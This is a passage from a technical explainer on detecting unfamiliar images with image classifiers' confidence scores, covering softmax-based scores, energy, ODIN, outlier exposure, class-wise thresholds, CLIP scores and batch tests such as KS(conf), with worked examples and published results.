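The limit on detection accuracy depends on the information the detector uses, which here is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Rescaling the MSP cannot raise this limit, because a number computed from the MSP alone contains no additional information about the image. The full set of logits or the network's features may differ more between normal and unfamiliar images, so researchers have looked for other scores.

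### Why most alarms can be false

Neither the AUROC nor TV takes into account how common unfamiliar images are. Suppose a woodland camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show animals that the classifier never learned. The monitor catches 60% of those and flags 5% of the rest:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 60 |
| Normal | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 555 |

Only 60 of the 555 alarms are right, or about one in nine. In general, if a share π of the images is unfamiliar, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, then

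share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% with no loss of detection. If TV were 0.2, as in the earlier example, the monitor could catch at most 25 of the 100 unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct.

False alarms take time to check, and Sun and Lampert cite studies of alarm systems in which operators who got too many began to ignore the alarms or switched the system off. They conclude that operators must be able to set the false-alarm rate as low as they like. A monitor that judges images one at a time can do this only by missing more unfamiliar images, so Sun and Lampert turned to testing whole batches.

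In some deployments, most images are unfamiliar. Underwater plankton cameras also photograph bubbles, fragments and floating particles, and *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that such images far outnumber the valuable ones. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 images show debris and that the monitor, as before, flags 60% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. It then flags 5,400 images of debris and 50 of plankton, so 99% of its alarms are correct. But it also accepts 3,600 images of debris and 950 of plankton, so almost four in five accepted images are debris.

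Which error rate matters depends on the deployment. For plankton, Han and colleagues mainly set the detector to keep 95% or 99% of plankton images and measure how many other images it lets through. They also set it to catch a fixed share of unfamiliar images and measure how many plankton images it flags by mistake. They report that the two error rates can be very different for the same detector.

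### How a change in the class mix moves the false-alarm rate

An operator who sets a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5% gets that rate only while the mix of classes stays the same. Suppose that the woodland monitor flags 2% of normal deer, 5% of normal foxes and 8% of normal badgers. Under label shift, each class looks as it did before, so these three rates stay the same. The overall rate is their average, weighted by how common each class is:

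| Class mix | Overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| equal shares | 5.0% |
| 90% deer, 5% foxes, 5% badgers | 2.5% |
| 5% deer, 5% foxes, 90% badgers | 7.6% |

If badgers became much more common, false alarms would rise by about half, and the operator might suspect that a new species had arrived. If deer became more common, false alarms would halve, which could hide the extra flags caused by a new species.

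Differences between classes can be much larger than this. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set a single threshold to flag 5% of normal images, using the largest logit instead of the MSP as the score. They then calculated the false alarm rate for each predicted class. The rates ranged from 2.5% to 8.8% for a CIFAR-10 network and from zero to 27.1% for a network with the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They point out that an attacker could send many images from a class with frequent false alarms to make operators less attentive to real alarms.

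Because a network may be more confident about some classes than others, a monitor can use a separate threshold for each class. The operator groups the normal images by the label that the network gives them and, for each label, finds the threshold that flags 5% of those images. The monitor then checks each new image against the threshold for the label the network assigns. If the network is usually more confident about deer than badgers, a score of 0.85 might be suspicious for an image it labels as a deer but normal for one it labels as a badger.

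Guarrera and colleagues simulated label shift 1,000 times, each time repeating the images of each class by a random factor of up to ten. With class-wise thresholds, the false-alarm rate stayed almost constant at 5%. This result may be too favourable. For the CIFAR-10 network, the rate for every label was within 0.1 percentage points of 5%, which suggests that they tested the thresholds on the same images they had used to set them.

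Class-wise thresholds also cannot keep the rate exactly constant, because the monitor has access only to the assigned label, not the true class. Some pictures labelled "deer" are really foxes, probably with low scores. If foxes become more common, they make up more of the pictures labelled "deer", and the monitor flags more than 5% of those pictures.

Using a separate threshold for each class had mixed effects on detection when the score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The rates below are averages over many collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds set to give a 5% false alarm rate.

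| Training images | Detection rate, one threshold | Detection rate, class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 43% |
| Traffic signs | 50% | 60% |
| ImageNet | 36% | 30% |

*(The CIFAR-10 row is for a design called WideResNet.)*

The method's main weakness is that it needs enough normal images of every class, as Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet's validation set has about 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so a threshold that flags 5% of a class depends on the two or three lowest scores. Rare classes in a real deployment would often have even fewer images.

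In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) set a threshold for each class to decide when a classifier should answer "not known" and leave the decision to a person. For each class, they average the full list of softmax probabilities over the correct predictions. The threshold is the distance from that average to the nearest incorrect prediction. The classifier accepts only predictions closer than this, which excludes every known mistake. The rule is strict because a single very confident mistake can shrink the accepted range for a whole class.

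### Results from 2025 and 2026

On broad collections of photographs, the MSP still gives a useful but imperfect ranking. Researchers now often test ImageNet networks on five standard sets of unfamiliar images. Across these sets, the MSP's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.88 for the network in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and from 0.77 to 0.94 for another network in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026). For both networks, the AUROC was lowest on SSB-hard, a set of categories chosen to resemble those of ImageNet, and highest on nature photographs from the website iNaturalist.

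Many practical classifiers learn from a much narrower range of images. In 2026, Yang and colleagues studied such classifiers using eight image collections, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and household waste. They left some classes out of the training data, then tested the networks on these new classes from the same domain and on images from other domains. The results below are averages over the eight collections for a ResNet-50 network.

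| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | False-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| from other domains | 0.81 | 51% |
| new classes from the same domain | 0.73 | 73% |

A monitor that flags half or three quarters of all normal images is of little use. Starting from DINOv2, which was trained on much more varied data, did not help after the usual further training on each collection, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.71. Under ordinary training, none of the other seven scores that Yang and colleagues tested got the false-alarm rate for new classes below 64% with either network. They describe detecting new classes within a single domain as largely unsolved.

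Pretraining made a clearer difference in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a study of African wildlife photographs. The study compared a network pretrained on ImageNet with three pretrained on animal images. Maximum softmax probability detected unfamiliar images best with the ImageNet network, on all four of the study's measures. This suggests that pretraining on varied images can be more useful than pretraining on closely related ones, at least for detection.

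Results on everyday photographs may also be a poor guide to specialised uses. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 collections of medical images, including microscope slides, surgical videos and brain scans. They found that an operator who chose the best method for natural images would probably get a worse one for medical images.

The clearest recent failure of the MSP is in plant disease classification. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a network on photographs of apple leaves to recognise four diseases and healthy leaves. Its accuracy, averaged over the five classes, was 93.4%. Shah then tested whether the network's confidence could be used to distinguish leaves from three kinds of unfamiliar image.

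| Unfamiliar images | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|
| textures | 0.775 |
| cars | 0.482 |
| flowers | 0.415 |

The AUROC is below 0.5 for cars and flowers, which means the network tended to be more confident on them than on leaves. Shah had expected cars to be the easiest to detect, because they look nothing like plants. For flowers, the paper's text instead gives an AUROC of 0.58, which is about one minus the table's figure, so one of the two is probably a mistake. With either figure, the MSP was nearly useless for detecting flowers.

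The same network's features still carried some information about the difference between flowers and leaves. Shah measured how far each image's features lay from the nearest training features, and this distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81.

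## Do other scores or training methods beat the maximum softmax probability?

The apple-leaf network that Shah tested was more confident on flowers than on leaves, although its features held information that could be used to distinguish the two. Some researchers have tried to use such information by computing a different score from the same network, and others by changing how the network is trained.

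### What the softmax leaves out

Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 10, 0 and 0, and another the logits 2, −8 and −8. The softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and the top logit leads the others by 10 in both cases, so both images have an MSP of 0.9999. The MSP therefore doesn't reflect that the first image activates its top class much more strongly than the second does.

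Two simple scores retain it. The maximum logit is the largest logit, and the energy score combines all of them:

energy = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The maximum logit is 10 for the first image and 2 for the second. The energies are about −10.0001 and −2.0001. Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so the second image is more suspicious by both scores.

The scores also treat the invented pictures from the woodland camera differently:

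| Picture | Logits (deer, fox, badger) | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 3.5, −1.0, −2.5 | 0.99 | 3.5 | −3.51 |
| Otter | 0.4, 0.1, −0.5 | 0.47 | 0.4 | −1.16 |
| Pony | 2.0, 2.0, −4.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | −2.69 |
| Dog | −1.75, 3.5, −1.75 | 0.99 | 3.5 | −3.51 |

The MSP is almost as low for the pony as for the otter. The other two scores place the pony between the otter and the deer because it strongly activates some familiar features. No score in the table separates the dog from the deer.

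The three scores are closely related:

energy = log(MSP) − maximum logit

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit and the energy score differ in how they treat classes below the top one. If the logit of the second class rises, the MSP falls, which suggests an unfamiliar image. The energy also falls, but lower energy suggests a familiar image. The maximum logit stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the MSP's treatment of these lower classes suited the network ResNet-50d, while the energy score's treatment suited MobileNetV3.

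### Generalized entropy and ODIN

Some scores keep the softmax but use more than its largest value. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. Generalized entropy (GEN), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a variant that gives more weight to small probabilities:

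GEN = p₁^γ (1 − p₁)^γ + … + p_K^γ (1 − p_K)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1

A class with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.35 to the ordinary entropy, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds only 0.007. With γ = 0.1, the same two classes add 0.87 and 0.50 to GEN. GEN can therefore pick up small changes in the probabilities of unlikely classes. But it uses only the softmax probabilities, so it gives the same score to logits of 10, 0 and 0 as to logits of 2, −8 and −8.

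ODIN, a method from 2018, makes two adjustments before it computes the MSP. It first divides all logits by a temperature T. This can change how images rank, as two invented sets of logits show:

| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| 6, 3, −6 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

ODIN also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence, then runs the network again. This should raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, widening the gap between them. The operator needs access to the network's internal calculations to find that direction, so ODIN does not work on a classifier that returns only its scores.

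The original tests of ODIN showed drastic improvements, but Sun and Lampert got much smaller ones in 2019 when they tried it on their five ImageNet networks. The gains in AUROC over the plain MSP were:

| Network | Unseen animals | Video frames |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| VGG19 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| NASNetAlarge | 0.06 | 0.00 |

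Even these figures overstate how well ODIN would work in deployment, because Sun and Lampert chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change that worked best on the same unfamiliar images, which an operator would not have in advance. For ResNet50, however, ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the unseen animals, above the upper limit of 0.68 that the total variation distance set for the MSP, so ODIN used information that the MSP lacks.

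### How the scores compare on current benchmarks

Most recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a benchmark with fixed sets of normal and unfamiliar images. It divides the unfamiliar images into near and far ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a collection of small photographs), and the far images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

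Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, ran the MSP and the energy score on the same ResNet-18 networks. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of the ImageNet classes.

| Training images | Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Detection rate, near | Detection rate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 52% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 39% | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 0.803 | 0.778 | 45% | 41% |
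| CIFAR-100 | energy | 0.809 | 0.798 | 44% | 43% |
| ImageNet-200 | MSP | 0.833 | 0.901 | 45% | 65% |
| ImageNet-200 | energy | 0.825 | 0.909 | 40% | 65% |

*(Detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.)*

The energy score ranked far images slightly better than the MSP did on all three collections, but it ranked near images better only for CIFAR-100. A score with a higher AUROC can still be a worse monitor. For far images on CIFAR-10, the energy score had the higher AUROC but detected 10 percentage points fewer of them than the MSP did at a 5% false-alarm rate. For the CIFAR-100 network, near images were easier to detect than far ones, so images that look very different to a person are not always easier for a network to detect.

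On a harder set of unfamiliar photographs called ImageNet-OOD, every score did badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) lists the share of unfamiliar images that 14 networks missed at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Converted into detection rates, the results for two of them are:

| Network | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23% | 20% | 18% | 22% |
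| ConvNeXt V2-L | 30% | 29% | 21% | 34% |

The newer network did better with every score, and best with the energy score, but even that combination missed two thirds of the images.

Changing the score also doesn't help if unfamiliar images strongly activate a known class. Gutbrod and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise surgical instruments. When it labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on normal images and 94% on images from another surgical collection. Many of the unfamiliar instruments had features close to those of graspers. Scores based on the network's outputs had an average AUROC of only 0.34 on that collection.

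Scores based on features may have more information to use in such cases. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) sum two measures of how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They report that the combination beat ODIN on both near and far images in all their experiments.

#### A rounding error that weakens the MSP

Rounding has made the MSP look worse than it is in some comparisons. In the usual 32-bit format, a softmax probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads all the others by about 17. If a network is very confident on most images, thousands of them can get a score of 1, and the MSP cannot rank them, but the maximum logit does not have this problem.

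In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to be both accurate and very confident. On CIFAR-10, it affected 82% of the network's scores. With 64-bit numbers, the AUROC for telling the network's mistakes from its correct predictions rose from 0.86 to 0.95. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. Either change takes little effort, so it is worth trying before replacing the MSP.

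### Training a network to be unsure

Ordinary training only ever shows a network images from its own classes. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of auxiliary images that belong to none of them, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for these images. The training loss is

loss = loss on normal images + α × KL(U ∥ p)

U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K, and p is the network's prediction for an auxiliary image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p is uniform and grows as p differs more from U. α sets the weight given to the auxiliary images. For three classes, a prediction of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a divergence of 0.93, while a prediction of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 has a divergence of only 0.01. Training therefore penalizes confident predictions on auxiliary images most.

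Shah also describes a training method specific to the energy score. The developer chooses one energy limit for normal images and a higher one for auxiliary images. Training penalizes a normal image above its limit, or an auxiliary image below its limit, by the square of the difference. If the limits are −10 and −3, the penalty is 4 for a normal image with an energy of −8 and also for an auxiliary image with an energy of −5. There is no penalty for a normal image at −12 or an auxiliary image at −2.

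Wan and colleagues compared outlier exposure with ordinary training on OpenOOD. They also tested LogitNorm, which needs no auxiliary images and trains the network on logits rescaled to a fixed overall length. The last column shows their own method, AOE. Each cell gives the AUROC for near images, then for far images.

| Training images | Ordinary training, MSP | LogitNorm | Outlier exposure | AOE |
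|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.923 / 0.967 | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.956 / 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.785 / 0.815 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.883 / 0.860 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.822 / 0.933 | 0.845 / 0.882 | 0.856 / 0.892 |

On the two CIFAR collections, outlier exposure helped far more than switching to the energy score did. It raised the detection rate for near images on CIFAR-10 from 52% to 80%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It lowered accuracy on normal images by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

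The benefit shrank on ImageNet-200, where outlier exposure made far images slightly harder to detect than ordinary training did. The auxiliary images may be part of the reason. For ImageNet-200, they came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which probably resemble the near test images more than the far ones. The CIFAR experiments used auxiliary images from a version of Tiny ImageNet, and the near test images included other Tiny ImageNet classes. An operator whose unfamiliar images look nothing like the auxiliary ones will probably see a smaller gain than in the CIFAR experiments.

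#### Over-softening

Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets make unfamiliar images harder to separate from normal ones. In their example, a network that knows cats, dogs and trucks receives a picture of a school bus as an auxiliary image. A uniform target trains the network to treat the bus as no more like a truck than like a cat, which they call over-softening.

Their remedy is to use a softened version of the network's own prediction as the target. Suppose the woodland network gives an auxiliary picture of a wolf the logits 1, 4 and 0 for deer, fox and badger:

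| Target | Deer | Fox | Badger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Softened prediction (T = 4) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The softened target lowers the network's confidence but still reflects the wolf's resemblance to a fox. AOE learns the temperature during training instead of fixing it in advance.

AOE improved on outlier exposure in nearly every comparison. The largest gain was for far images on CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 0.814 to 0.860. The theory behind it is less convincing. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the average confidence on normal and on unfamiliar images, and argue that excessive softening reduces this upper limit, but that does not show that the gap itself shrinks. Over-softening also cannot make the auxiliary images themselves look more familiar, because a perfectly uniform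 prediction has the lowest possible MSP, so any harm must come from its effect on other images.

One of their checks also suggests that preserved resemblance is not the whole explanation. They tried two variants of AOE that appear to use random targets, which carry no information about what an auxiliary image looks like. For far images on CIFAR-100, these variants also did better than uniform targets, with AUROCs of 0.836 and 0.841. But the results varied considerably between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.022.

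### Does the ordinary training objective matter?

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared it with three alternatives:

- Prototype loss gives each class a central point among the features and trains images to lie close to the point of their own class.
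- Triplet loss trains images of the same class to lie closer together than images of different classes.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank images of a class above all other images.

They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each objective on each of three datasets and tested the models on OpenOOD. Each cell gives the accuracy on normal images, followed by the AUROC for near and far out-of-distribution images.

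| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0%, 0.882 / 0.910 | 77.1%, 0.809 / 0.805 | 86.7%, 0.835 / 0.912 |
| Prototype | 95.1%, 0.879 / 0.913 | 78.2%, 0.800 / 0.799 | 86.1%, 0.808 / 0.897 |
| Triplet | 93.6%, 0.889 / 0.923 | 69.0%, 0.770 / 0.805 | 68.1%, 0.744 / 0.847 |
| Average precision | 94.9%, 0.888 / 0.923 | 77.2%, 0.793 / 0.777 | 86.7%, 0.825 / 0.905 |

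The alternatives to cross-entropy had a small advantage with ten classes and mostly lost it with 100 or 200. Genç and colleagues conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because each objective was paired with its own score. The cross-entropy networks used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which had done better than the MSP on separate validation images. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image.

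Other training choices can matter more. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection scores on 56 ImageNet classifiers, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. The classifiers all had the same ResNet-50 design but were trained in different ways, for example with blended images or longer training schedules.

No score was best for every network. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and score explained another 21%, more than either the network or the score did alone. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, at 5.2 out of 21. It did especially well on the standard ResNet-50 and worse on many of the other networks. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned such methods to the standard network because they usually test on it.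 The MSP was in the lower part of the ranking.

More accurate networks were not reliably better at detection. The average AUROC rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending two images and their labels, also push the largest logits of normal and unfamiliar images closer together. A developer who retrains a classifier for better accuracy should therefore retest its monitor.

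### What counts as a failure?

How scores rank depends on whether the researchers want to detect new classes or wrong labels, because different scores suit the two goals. If the woodland network labels a badly blurred deer "fox", a monitor meant to find new species should accept the picture, because deer are a known class, but a monitor meant to catch wrong labels should flag it.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that most research on unfamiliar images tests for the wrong goal. Researchers usually say they want to prevent a classifier's mistakes, but then measure how well a score finds images from another source. On such a test, a detector does better if it accepts familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The test also depends on an often arbitrary line between familiar and unfamiliar images. For example, a photo of a deer in light fog is hardly a new kind of image, and nobody can say exactly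 how much fog would make it one. It is much clearer whether the classifier has labeled the photo wrongly.

They propose to judge scores by the errors left among the predictions the monitor accepts, using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The evaluator accepts predictions one at a time, from most to least confident, records the error rate among those accepted at each step, and averages these rates. Suppose a network makes four predictions and one is wrong. If the wrong prediction has the third-highest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.15. If it has the lowest confidence, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.06.

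The results below are for convolutional networks, the older of the two designs that Jaeger and colleagues tested. In the rows with new classes, they counted every accepted image of a new class as an error and removed the images of familiar classes that the network had mislabelled.

| Training images | Test images | AURC, MSP | AURC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | familiar | 0.070 | 0.088 |
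| CIFAR-100 | corrupted | 0.289 | 0.312 |
| CIFAR-100 | with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| CIFAR-100 | with new classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.321 | 0.270 |
| Camera traps | familiar | 0.062 | 0.090 |
| Camera traps | with new species | 0.217 | 0.240 |

The maximum logit was clearly better than the maximum softmax probability at rejecting the Tiny ImageNet classes, but worse at everything else in the table, including new species in camera-trap images. Across all their tests, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat softmax-based scores over a realistic range of failures. Methods designed to find unfamiliar images had an advantage mainly on new classes that looked very different from the training set.

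Krumpl and colleagues, by contrast, want a detector's score to reflect whether an image is unfamiliar, regardless of whether the classifier labels familiar images correctly. They compared the MSP with two scores based on features. KNN measures the distance to nearby training images, and GRAM measures whether features occur together as they do in training images. The AUROCs are averages over their 56 networks.

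| Task | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct from wrong predictions, familiar images only | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| unfamiliar images from correctly labelled familiar ones | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| unfamiliar images from wrongly labelled familiar ones | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The MSP was slightly better than the other two at separating unfamiliar images from those that the network labelled correctly. It also gives low scores to familiar images that the network gets wrong. This helps an operator who wants to keep wrong labels out of the records, but it hinders one who is looking for new species, because blurred photos of deer will fill the list of alarms. GRAM did no better than chance at finding the network's mistakes, so a monitor based on it alone would not reliably catch them.

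*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) notes that Xia and Bouganis found this trade-off in many methods that improve on the MSP for unfamiliar images. Xia and Bouganis responded with SIRC, which adjusts a softmax score using a second signal from the network's features.

#### Using two scores

An operator can also use one score to detect unfamiliar images and another to detect mistakes, and accept an image only if it passes both thresholds. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images. It counted an error whenever a label was wrong or an unfamiliar image was accepted.

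The MSP alone remained hard to beat. For an ImageNet network with near images in the mixture, the MSP had an AURC of 0.241, compared with 0.303 for the maximum logit and 0.356 for the energy score. SIRC was slightly better than the MSP on CIFAR-100 but slightly worse on ImageNet.

Adding a second score to the MSP helped mainly with far images. With the Mahalanobis distance as the second score, the ImageNet network's AURC fell from 0.098 to 0.077 for far images, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 for near ones. These are best-case figures, because Li and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test images themselves. A second score cannot make the result worse when thresholds are chosen this way, because they could always set its threshold so low that it rejects nothing.

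The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test with CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then tested the monitor on handwritten digits. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if most accepted images have correct labels and the monitor accepts most of the familiar images that the network labels correctly.

| Monitor | F1, thresholds set in advance | F1, best possible thresholds |
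|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.244 | 0.272 |
| ReAct (a score that limits unusually strong features) alone | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| both | 0.260 | 0.319 |

Adding the second score raised the MSP's result by 0.016. Using thresholds suited to the wrong kind of unfamiliar image lowered the combined monitor's result by 0.059, almost four times as much.

### Classifiers that compare images with text

Some newer classifiers have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, the best-known vision-language model, has one network for images and one for text. From a large collection of captioned images, it learned to produce similar lists of numbers for matching images and texts. To classify an image, the operator writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a deer", and CLIP picks the description whose numbers are most similar to the image's.

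*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) gives the formula for the class probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c / τ) / (exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ))

Here s_c is the cosine similarity between the picture and the description of class c, a number between −1 and 1, and τ is a temperature. The formula is the softmax function with similarities in place of logits. The largest of these probabilities is the maximum concept matching (MCM) score, which *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits to Ming and colleagues (2022).

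Suppose an image of a deer has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 to the labels "deer", "fox" and "badger", and an image of an otter has similarities of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21. With a temperature of 0.01, the MCM score is 0.997 for the deer and 0.67 for the otter.

MCM discards the same information as the MSP. If all three of the deer's similarities fell by 0.10, its MCM score would stay the same, whereas the maximum logit, which is the largest similarity on its own, would fall by 0.10. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) nevertheless states that MCM generally separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the maximum logit does. The paper's explanation is that the maximum logit ignores how the picture compares with the other classes.

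#### Adding descriptions of what the classes are not

With a vision-language model, unlike an ordinary classifier, the operator can add other descriptions without any training. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises several methods that build on this:

- Negative-label methods add names of things outside the list of classes.
- CLIPN adds descriptions that contain a negation, such as a photo without a deer.
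- SimLabel checks whether a picture also matches labels related to its predicted class.

The effect of a negative label depends on how closely it matches the new image. If the operator adds "otter" and an otter image's similarity to it is 0.29, the three known classes together keep less than 1% of the probability. If the operator doesn't think of otters and adds "seal" instead, and the similarity is 0.25, the known classes keep about 17%. A badly chosen label can also cause false alarms. For example, adding "dog" could take probability away from "fox" on images of real foxes.

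According to *CLASP* (2026), another successor, GL-MCM, also compares the class descriptions with local regions of the image. LoCoOp and similar methods adjust the descriptions using a small number of labelled images, and some of them construct artificial outliers to do this. For medical images, researchers have trained specialised models such as BiomedCLIP.

CLIP's broad training does not by itself make unfamiliar images easy to detect. The 14 networks tested on ImageNet-OOD included a large one with CLIP pretraining. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 31% of the unfamiliar images with the MSP and 37% with the energy score, only slightly more than the ConvNeXt network did.

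## What can a batch of confidence scores reveal that a single image cannot?

A fall in confidence that is too small to expose any one odd image can still show that the stream of images has changed. Suppose the woodland classifier's confidence on normal images averages 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and a dirty lens lowers the average to 0.84. The fall is only a fifth of a standard deviation, so one score of 0.84 is no evidence of a dirty lens. An average over many images varies much less than a single score does. For m independent images,

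standard deviation of the average = 0.15 / √m

The table shows how often a monitor would detect the dirty lens if it raised an alarm when a batch's average confidence was low, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

| Images in the batch | Standard deviation of the average | Alarm if the average is below | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.623 | 7% |
| 25 | 0.030 | 0.821 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.845 | 64% |
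| 400 | 0.0075 | 0.858 | 99% |

*(The figures assume bell-shaped distributions, which is only a rough approximation for single scores.)*

The false-alarm rate stays fixed because the threshold moves closer to the normal average as the batch grows. The total variation limit also applies to batches, but it then depends on the distributions of whole batches, which overlap less as the batches grow.

The calculation assumes the images are independent. If one deer triggers 20 nearly identical pictures, those pictures carry little more information than a single picture. The average then varies more than the formula implies, and the monitor raises too many false alarms.

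### Tests for low average confidence

The monitor in the table uses a z-test, which assumes that a batch's average confidence follows a bell curve. Sun and Lampert tried this test on the five ImageNet networks whose single-image results appear above. It often raised more false alarms than intended, especially on small batches. Confidence scores tend to pile up at high values, so the average of a few scores does not follow a bell curve.

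Their mean test avoids the assumption. It draws many batches from a collection of normal images, averages the confidence in each, and sets the threshold so that at most the chosen share of batch averages falls below it. This kept false alarms at the intended rate, but the operator has to repeat the sampling to change that rate.

Sun and Lampert also tested the predicted labels alone, by comparing each label's frequency in a batch with its usual frequency. This test produced far too many false alarms. It is reliable only when the expected number of images in each class is at least about five, but a batch of 1,000 images spread over 1,000 classes contains an average of one per class.

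### KS(conf)

Sun and Lampert propose KS(conf), which compares the whole distribution of confidence scores with the distribution seen in normal operation. The name stands for "Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of confidences", after a standard statistical test for comparing distributions.

The operator first collects confidence scores on n normal images and sorts them from c₁ to c_n. (Sun and Lampert call this step calibration, but it has nothing to do with agreement between confidence and accuracy.) The method then maps any confidence score c to its approximate rank among these reference scores. If c lies between c_k and c_{k+1}, its mapped score is

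F(c) = k/(n + 1) + (c − c_k) / ((n + 1)(c_{k+1} − c_k))

where c₀ is 0 and c_{n+1} is 1. With four reference scores of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98, for example, a new score of 0.85 lies halfway between the second and third, so its mapped score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A score of 0.50 maps to about 0.17.

On normal images, the mapped scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 30% of them should be below 0.3, and half should be below 0.5. KS(conf) measures how far a new batch departs from this. It sorts the m mapped scores from u₁ to u_m and finds the largest gap between the observed share of scores up to each value and the expected share. The observed share jumps by 1/m at every score, so it is enough to check just before and just after each jump:

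KS = the largest value, over all k, of u_k − (k − 1)/m and k/m − u_k

Take a batch of five images with mapped scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60.

| k | u_k | u_k − (k − 1)/5 | k/5 − u_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
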